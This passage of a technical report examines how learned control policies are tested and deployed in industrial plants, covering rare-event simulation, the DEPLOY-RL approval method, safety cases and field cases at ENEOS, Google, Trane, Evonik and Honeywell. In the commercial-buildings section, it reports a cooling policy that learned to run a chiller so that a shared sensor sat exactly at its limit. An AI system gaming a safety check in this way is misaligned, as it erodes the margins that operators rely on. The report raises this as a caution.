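*Rare-event simulation* covers methods that estimate very small probabilities without waiting for the event to happen by chance. One of them, *importance sampling*, makes rare conditions common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a sensor fault occurs in one batch in 10,000. Engineers can simulate 2,000 batches and put the fault into half of them. Each batch with a fault then counts for 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a normal batch. If 50 of those batches overheat, and none of the others do, the estimated chance of overheating is

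50 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 0.000005 per batch.

In 2,000 ordinary simulated batches, the engineers would probably have seen no sensor faults at all.

Another method, *multilevel splitting*, breaks the path to an accident into stages. The simulator records every run that reaches 8 K and starts new runs from those states. It then records which of these reach 9 K, and repeats the process for 10 K. If 2 per cent of runs get through each stage, the probability of reaching 10 K is

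0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008.

With 10,000 runs per stage, or 30,000 in total, the standard error is about 12 per cent of the estimate if the runs are independent. Direct simulation would need about 8.5 million runs for the same precision.

Both methods save computing time, but neither adds any knowledge about the plant. For example, if the engineers have underestimated how often sensors fail, the mistake will carry over into the importance sampling estimate.

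### DEPLOY-RL

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) combine a form of stress testing with a statistical rule for deciding whether a trained policy should run. They argue that earlier stress-testing methods can find failures but do not show whether an operator should use the policy. Their method can approve the policy, reject it, or abstain, in which case a conventional controller runs the plant.

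The team first specifies the conditions that the policy must handle, such as sensor noise, delays and drift, and how likely each is. In their experiments, 70 per cent of this mix was normal operation and 30 per cent was stress. Each simulated run gets a score:

score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time as a share of the run).

A run fails if its score is below 0.8, and a policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5 per cent of the specified conditions. This is a loose standard for a dangerous process. A run that spends a fifth of its time outside the limits loses only 0.1 for the violations, so it can still pass if the other two terms are small.

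The next step is a *boundary search*, which looks for the conditions where the policy changes from passing to failing. After 50 initial runs, a Gaussian process predicts the score in every untested condition. The program then picks the condition x with the highest value of

−|predicted score − 0.8| + β × uncertainty + γ × weight.

The first term favours conditions close to the pass mark, and the second favours those where the prediction is uncertain. The weight is larger for conditions that the plant is likely to meet, because the exact position of the boundary matters little in conditions it will almost never reach. The search needed an average of 152 runs per policy, compared with 185 for the alternative that needed the fewest.

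A small neural network then turns the results of the search into a predicted risk, p̂, between 0 and 1. Such predictions can be overconfident, so the researchers correct them with *conformal calibration*, which uses past errors to set a margin. They took 500 other policies and determined by separate simulations whether each was safe (y = 0) or unsafe (y = 1). The error for each policy is

s = max(0, y − p̂),

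so it counts only when the network has underestimated the risk of an unsafe policy. The margin q is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors, which about 90 per cent of the policies do not exceed. The rule is then:

- approve if p̂ + q ≤ 0.05;
- reject if p̂ > 0.05;
- abstain otherwise.

If q is 0.03, for example, the method approves a policy with a predicted risk of 0.01, abstains at 0.04 and rejects at 0.20.

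### How well it worked

Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant with 52 measured variables, 12 control inputs and 21 standard disturbances. The table gives averages over the two simulations. "Unsafe approvals" is the share of approved policies that were unsafe, and "decided" is the share of policies that the method approved or rejected. PPO and the two conventional controllers ran without an approval test, so their figures show how often the controllers fell short of the standard.

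| Method | Unsafe approvals (%) | Decided (%) | Search runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4 | 88.6 | 152 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 8.6 | 79.8 | 320 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 9.2 | 81.4 | 280 |
| Robust MPC | 11.2 | 71.4 | — |
| PID | 22.3 | 94.1 | — |
| PPO | 29.4 | 97.2 | — |

On the Tennessee Eastman process alone, 5.1 per cent of approvals were unsafe. When the researchers adjusted every method to decide in 85 per cent of cases, 4.8 per cent of DEPLOY-RL's approvals were unsafe overall, compared with 7.2 per cent for the best alternative, a somewhat smaller advantage than in the table. Removing the option to abstain raised unsafe approvals to 16.4 per cent.

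When a policy abstains, safety depends on the controller that takes over. In the study, this fallback was robust MPC with its limits tightened by 15 per cent. The ordinary version of that controller failed to meet the same standard more than twice as often as the approved policies did. A plant would therefore need to test its fallback controller as carefully as the policy.

The results also got worse when conditions differed from the specification. With a 10 per cent mismatch, 7.2 per cent of approvals were unsafe, and with a 30 per cent mismatch, 19.4 per cent were. Regular recalibration on new data reduced the unsafe share at 30 per cent mismatch to 9.2 per cent, but at a real plant someone would first have to notice the mismatch.

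### Why the guarantee does not cover one plant

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, which is narrower than it first appears:

P(the method approves the policy and the policy is unsafe) ≤ 10 per cent.

The probability is an average over many policies. If a team put 1,000 policies through the process, it should expect at most about 100 to be both unsafe and approved. The guarantee does not mean that an approved policy has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. If the method approved only 500 policies, 100 unsafe ones would be a fifth of the approvals. And if only 8 per cent of the policies were unsafe, the method could approve all 1,000 and still satisfy the guarantee.

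The proof requires the new policy to be *exchangeable* with the 500 used for calibration, meaning it must be like another random draw from the same pool. Jang and colleagues built their pool by training with 18 combinations of settings and 28 random seeds. A company would normally train many policies and install the one with the best results, but the researchers list such selection as one way to break the assumption. A policy from a different algorithm or for a different plant would also fall outside the pool. When the researchers applied the method across their two processes, unsafe approvals rose to between 12 and 15 per cent.

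Random testing is a simpler and more direct way to assess a single policy. If engineers draw 59 conditions at random from the specification and the policy passes in all of them, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 5 per cent of conditions. This needs no calibration pool, whereas labelling 500 calibration policies with 500 runs each takes 250,000 runs. The short test rejects many acceptable policies, since one that fails in 2 per cent of conditions would pass only 30 per cent of the time. A longer test that permits a few failures would reject fewer of them. The boundary search is still useful for finding where the policy fails, which random testing does less efficiently.

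All of these runs took place in a simulator, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend combining their method with checks on the simulator, shadow mode and regular recalibration. Their limits for the paper mill, on the paper's weight and moisture, concern product quality. A 5 per cent failure rate may be tolerable for those limits, but it is very far from anything in the SIL table.

### Safety cases

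Since no single test is enough, engineers can combine different kinds of evidence in a *safety case*, also called an assurance case. This is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* proposes safety cases as a replacement for the usual rules, in which the SIL determines the required measures, because those rules hardly fit machine learning. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, similarly concludes that developers need alternative arguments because the methods used to build AI differ so much from those the standards recommend. It describes ten areas these arguments should cover, including hazards, data, verification, security, human factors and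 maintenance.

For the example reactor, the main claim might be that a burst vessel will happen no more than once in 20,000 years. The argument could then rest on these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The SIS fails at most once in 2,000 times | Calculations for SIL 3, component records, regular tests | Shared equipment, missed tests |
| The relief valve works nine times in ten | Design calculations, inspection | Blockage, a faster reaction than expected |
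| The reactor needs the SIS at most once a year | Proof for the safety filter, 300 simulated upsets, a supervised trial | Deposits, sensor faults, a wrong model |
| These claims stay true | Monitoring, a review before each retraining | Unrecorded changes |

The policy has to meet a much less demanding requirement under this arrangement than it would under a SIL. Conventional equipment provides the large reductions in risk, and the policy only has to avoid needing that equipment more than once a year. Showing this through operation alone would still take three years of failure-free running, so at first much of the evidence has to come from the proof and the simulations.

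The separate pieces of evidence may share a weakness. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous action in 1 per cent of upsets and the filter misses 1 per cent of dangerous actions. If these failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through in one upset in 10,000. But if the policy and the filter both assume a cooling capacity that deposits have since reduced, they could fail together, and the true rate could be close to one in 100. A reviewer should therefore check which assumptions the proof, the simulations and the filter share.

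Critics can fairly object that a safety case gives too much freedom to a company that wants to install a policy, because the company can choose evidence that favours the policy. A SIL comes with a fixed list of techniques that an assessor can check. The IET acknowledges that there are no generally agreed norms yet for good safety practice with AI, and recommends caution where the consequences could be severe. Independent review helps, and so does stating in advance which observations would make the plant withdraw the policy.

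Operating data are well suited to that last purpose because they can refute a claim much faster than they can confirm it. If the reactor needs its SIS only once a year, the chance of two shutdowns in the first month is about 1 in 300. An operator who sees two should return the reactor to its old controller and find out which part of the argument was wrong.

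## Where have learned policies run real plants, and what kept them safe?

In their 2025 review of 62 studies from the process industries, Paz Ramos and Busboom found that researchers had tested most learned policies mainly in simulation rather than in real plants. They searched ScienceDirect and IEEE Xplore for papers that mention reinforcement learning together with "process industries" or "process manufacturing", and added title searches for words such as "refinery" and "steel". From 192 records, they removed duplicates, items without peer review and clearly off-topic papers, then read the other 115 in full and kept 62.

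About half of the 62 studies concern process control. A few used physical equipment, including one in which a policy trained in simulation and then controlled a three-tank system. The refinery studies deal with production scheduling, not the control of a running unit, and water treatment is not among the nine industries covered.

The review is a better guide to what researchers publish than to what plants use. It includes only papers in English, and its coverage ends in 2024. It leaves out company announcements, which are the only source for some of the longest industrial runs, and its search terms were unlikely to find work on cooling buildings or data centres.

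### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

A learned policy has reportedly controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for more than four years. The plant belonged to JSR until April 2022, when ENEOS bought the business and renamed it ENEOS Materials. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while heating the column with as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could upset the column by suddenly changing the air temperature.

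ENEOS chose this column because conventional control had not solved the problem. According to Control Global, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the company did not want to replace PID or advanced control where they already worked well.

The learning algorithm is called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). Yokogawa developed it with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018, and tried it on a three-tank training rig and a simulated chemical plant before approaching a real one. The project with JSR began in August 2020. The accounts by Yokogawa (2022) and Control Global describe four stages:

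1. Engineers built a simulator of the column, and the policy learned in it. The 2022 announcement mentions design information as the basis for the simulator, while the 2026 article mentions plant data. The team may have used both.
2. They checked the policy against past records, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then against live data. They looked at stability and product quality, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the team could not explain the policy's behaviour, or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.
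3. For six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
4. The policy then moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms, emergency shutdown and interlocks (devices that block an action unless certain conditions hold) stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off. In Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

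Yokogawa lists a "small number of learning trials" among the algorithm's advantages but gives no figure in the announcement. The trials took place in the simulator, so this case does not show that a policy can learn from a small number of trials on a working column.

The third stage was practical only because the process is slow. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators have about 17,500 recommendations to review over six months. A policy that acted once a minute would have produced about 260,000, too many to check properly.

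The first continuous test ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The companies report no manual takeover and no off-specification product during the test. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced in March 2023 that ENEOS would formally adopt the system after almost a year of testing. By then the system had worked through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. The same policy stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. Sakura said in 2026 that the system had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

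By the rule of three, four years without a failure would support a failure rate of at most one in about 16 months. That rate excludes any bad actions that the rule-based limits blocked, and neither announcement gives a count of those.

### What the 40 per cent means

The companies report that the policy cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40 per cent compared with manual control. A footnote to the 2023 announcement limits this figure to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so it does not apply to the total steam used by the column or the plant.

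It also does not show that RL beats MPC. Yokogawa states that PID and advanced control could not automate this task, but reports no trial of a newly designed MPC controller on the column. Some of the saving may come from adjusting the valves more consistently than a busy operator can, and another automatic controller might have done the same.

All the performance figures come from the two companies. *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls Plant for 35 Days*, published in JPT, a professional society's magazine, repeats their announcement. Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The professor who praises the results in both announcements helped develop the algorithm. The claim that the 2022 test was a world first is based on Yokogawa's own survey.

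ENEOS's continued use of the policy is more persuasive than any of these figures. The company would have to pay for spoiled butadiene or an unplanned shutdown, so it has good reason to switch off a policy that causes trouble. However, continued use shows only that the policy is good enough to keep, and is weak evidence of how much steam it saves.

Long use also weakens the fallback, which is manual control of these two valves. After four years of watching the policy, operators have had much less practice controlling them by hand. ENEOS would need to keep training them, as CISA's guidance recommends.

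### From one column to a product

Yokogawa has since installed the algorithm at a much larger site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In October 2025, the company announced that several coordinated FKDPP agents were directly controlling acid gas removal there (Yokogawa, 2025). In this process, a liquid containing amines absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, and the plant then heats the liquid with steam to reuse it.

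The approach at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant resembled the one in Yokkaichi. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the agents trained in a simulator, and Yokogawa checked them before connecting them to a control system that kept the plant's existing safety functions. The agents took over the unit in three phases. Cook (2025), in *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant*, reports that amine and steam use has fallen by 10 to 15 per cent and electricity use by about 5 per cent since installation. A detailed evaluation was still under way when the companies announced these results.

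The technology is now a standard product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of the company's main plant control system that supports AI control, on sale from 19 November 2026. Customers also no longer need a hand-built simulator. PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) describes a Yokogawa scheme in which software builds a simulator from two years of plant history, trains a policy in it and sends the policy to a controller on site.

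This makes a project cheaper, but the simulator has the same gaps as the records. In Yokkaichi, a long review by engineers and operators partly made up for such gaps. A customer who buys a standard function may be tempted to do a shorter review. Yokogawa warns buyers that learning does not guarantee the best control model, and that performance depends on the equipment and the quality of the data.

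### Cooling Google's data centres

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also started with advice. From 2016, its system recommended settings for cooling Google's data centres, and operators decided whether to apply them. The operators found this too much work and asked for automatic control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the automatic system. Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system then picks the action predicted to use the least energy among those that meet the safety constraints.

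Several safeguards limit what the policy can do to the equipment. The program discards actions whose effects it cannot predict confidently and checks the rest against limits set by the operators. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen action against a separate list of limits. If the policy breaks a constraint, control moves automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes in the equipment. Operators can return to the old rules at any time. Google deliberately kept the policy within a narrower operating range than the equipment allows, and so gave up some of the possible savings.

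Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent over nine months. The baseline is the data centres' performance before AI control, so changes in weather, server load or equipment could explain part of the improvement.

Researchers disagree about whether this system uses reinforcement learning (RL). *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes it as RL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed RL without a public primary source, because it may be predictive control with a learned model. This matters little for safety, because either way the choice of action depends on a neural network's predictions and needs the same checks.

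A separate Google project let a policy explore on live equipment. Lazic and Boutilier (2018) report in *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* that an agent with little prior knowledge learned to regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor after a few hours of exploration, and did so more efficiently than the existing PID controllers. A few hours were enough because the agent learned a model of the floor and used it to plan.

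### Two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the most informative account of a real deployment. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, a supplier of building controls, on the cooling plants of a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the policy chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. The team had no accurate simulator, so the policy could not use one.

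Ten neural networks predict the energy use and the important measurements over the next 15 minutes for up to 100,000 candidate actions. The program rejects an action if, for any limit,

average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions > limit.

The controller usually picked the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks disagreed. In 5 per cent of decisions, about 14 a day, it explored by favouring promising actions on which the networks disagreed. The team retrained the networks every day.

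The comparison with the old controller was unusually careful. At each site, the policy and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The policy used about 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less in the mixed-use complex. Engineers had improved the rule-based controllers beforehand, so the baseline was probably better than at a typical site. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment was near full capacity and the policy had fewer choices.

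### Problems the team met

The old records were nearly useless for training, like the example reactor's records under u = 2x, and for the same reason. The networks learned to predict energy use from the conditions alone, without using the actions. The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal this, because the predictions were accurate as long as the old controller was running.

The researchers found the fault by changing one action in a recorded state and comparing the model's predicted change in energy use with what cooling experts expected. For example, running two chillers at low load should use more energy than running one. They built a few dozen such expectations into a test that became the main criterion for releasing a new model. To pass it, they cut the model's inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and trained it only on data from the policy's own operation, although they had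 about ten times as much data from the old controller.

Writing down the safety limits was also difficult. Building managers could recognise a bad situation when they saw one, but had never had to list every rule in advance. The final list had 59 limits on actions and 24 on later measurements. Some limits conflicted and left no permitted action. When that happened, control returned to the old rule-based controller until the team and the managers had resolved the conflict. The program could guarantee that it would meet the limits on actions, but whether it met the limits on measurements depended on how well its networks could predict them. Luo and colleagues report that it met the measurement limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did.

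The team also used hand-written rules, instead of the networks, to choose how many chillers to run. This was because a chiller was not supposed to switch on or off more than once in two hours, and the networks had a horizon of only 15 minutes.

The researchers count one learned behaviour as an improvement, but it would be worrying in a chemical plant. A chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the shared water pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The policy learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, so that the shared sensor read exactly 45 °F. This saves energy and respects the limit if the shared sensor is right. If the chiller's sensor is right, the water is 2 °F too warm. Building occupants might not notice, but a reactor could lose part of its safety margin without triggering an alarm.

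If the policy broke a limit by more than the permitted amount, the plant automatically returned to the rule-based controller. Engineers at Google or Trane could also switch the policy off if they disliked its recommendations, and Trane had to turn it back on by hand. These safeguards worked for three months at two sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* accepts the results as evidence for RL in commercial cooling but notes that two field experiments are not a broad, lasting rollout.

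### Two announcements from 2026

Not all systems that companies call "AI" contain a learned policy. In November 2026, Evonik described COMPAS, which its subsidiary Evonik Oxeno uses at plants in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. Engineers simulated more than a million operating conditions with physical models checked against plant data, then trained neural networks to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. The software uses current measurements to recommend an efficient way to run the plant, and operators decide whether to follow the advice.

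COMPAS is therefore a fast predictive model that advises operators. Its safety depends on those operators and the existing controls, much as DeepThermal's did at the coal-fired power stations that used it.

In its first applications, which include the purification of 1-butene, COMPAS cut steam use per tonne of product by about 6 per cent. This is not directly comparable with the 40 per cent cut in Yokkaichi, which applied only to the steam used to hold the liquid level. If holding the level took 15 per cent of the steam in the ENEOS column, that cut would also save 6 per cent of the column's total.

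The other system is harder to classify. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports a live proof of concept at the petrochemical company Borouge's complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Honeywell's platform combines the company's process expertise with "AI models" to make both recommendations and automated decisions. Its agents detect abnormal situations and help to resolve them on the operator's behalf. That description could fit a learned policy, a predictive model or a language-model assistant, so the project can't yet count as evidence for any of them.

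The two companies say large efficiency gains are possible, but this is not a measured result. A useful report would give the number of abnormal events, what the system did in each, and how often an operator overruled it.

### How the deployments compare

The table compares three of these cases with two from earlier sections, the ETA factory's heating network in Darmstadt and the power stations that used DeepThermal.

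| | ENEOS column | Google data centres | Two commercial buildings | Darmstadt heating network | Chinese power stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control layer | Two valves, directly | Supervisory | Supervisory | Supervisory | Advice only |
| Training source | Simulator | Plant data | Plant data, mostly the policy's own | Simulator | Plant records and a simulator fitted to them |
| Action limits | Rule-based limits, interlocks | Narrowed range, two separate checks | 59 fixed limits, 24 predicted ones | Minimum running time for gas units | Operators' judgement |
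| Fallback | Manual control | On-site rules | Rule-based controller | Rule-based controller | Operators keep their own settings |
| Human role | Approved each action for six months, now monitors | Supervises, can take over | Switches the policy on, can stop it | Does not approve single actions | Makes every change |
| Duration | Over four years | Nine months reported | Three months at each site | Three days | One to two hours per test |
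| Baseline | Manual control | Past performance | Improved rules on alternate days | Rule-based control | Start of each test |

In every case, the plant could return to a way of operating it had used before the policy. The four policies that acted directly also had limited authority. Three worked above conventional controllers, and the fourth moved valves itself but controlled only two. All of them worked on processes slow enough for a decision every few minutes, which gave a fallback or an operator time to respond.

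The published accounts credit these ordinary engineering measures with keeping the plants safe. None describes a mathematical proof that the policy would keep the plant within its limits, and none gives enough information to separate the policy's contribution from the safeguards'.

None of the five policies controlled a reaction that can run away. The ENEOS column comes closest to a hazardous process because butadiene is highly flammable, but a rising liquid level usually gives more warning than a runaway reaction. Four years of good results on that column are therefore weak evidence that a learned policy would be safe on a reactor like the one in the worked example.

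The reported savings tend to be larger where the baseline is weaker. They were 40 per cent of the relevant steam compared with manual control, about 30 per cent compared with past performance, and 9 to 13 per cent compared with improved rules on alternate days. In Darmstadt, where the researchers ran both controllers under matched demand, the policy saved no money. The plants differ too much for this to prove that weak baselines inflate the results, but a buyer should ask what the baseline was before considering the percentage saved. No case in the table includes a comparison with MPC.

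### The trials nobody publishes

Companies seldom announce failed trials, because suppliers have products to sell and plant owners gain little from publicising wasted money or a near miss. Academic researchers also find it easier to publish improvements than disappointments. Lademann and colleagues' report on Darmstadt is a valuable exception.

Selective publication can badly distort the apparent success rate, even if every published result is accurate. Suppose companies run 40 trials and 10 succeed, a true rate of 25 per cent. If they publish eight of the successes and three of the failures, readers see eight successes in 11 trials, or 73 per cent.

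Companies also choose where to hold a trial. ENEOS looked for a process with a clear control problem, useful data and a likely benefit. Trane's engineers repaired and tuned the cooling plants to prepare them for AI. These decisions are sensible, but they mean the results do not predict how a learned policy would perform on a randomly chosen unit, with poor sensors and nobody free to spend six months reviewing recommendations.

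There are probably also successful installations that outsiders don't know about, because a company that saves money with a learned policy may prefer not to tell its competitors. Yokogawa's decision to build the function into its main control system suggests that it expects customers. But unpublished successes cannot help another plant judge the risk, because nobody else can examine the safeguards or the conditions in which they worked.

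Suppliers and plant owners could reduce the bias by registering a trial before it starts, as medical researchers do. They would record the baseline, the measure of success and the conditions under which operators would stop the policy. Afterwards they would report every time operators took over and every action the limits blocked, whether or not the trial went well.
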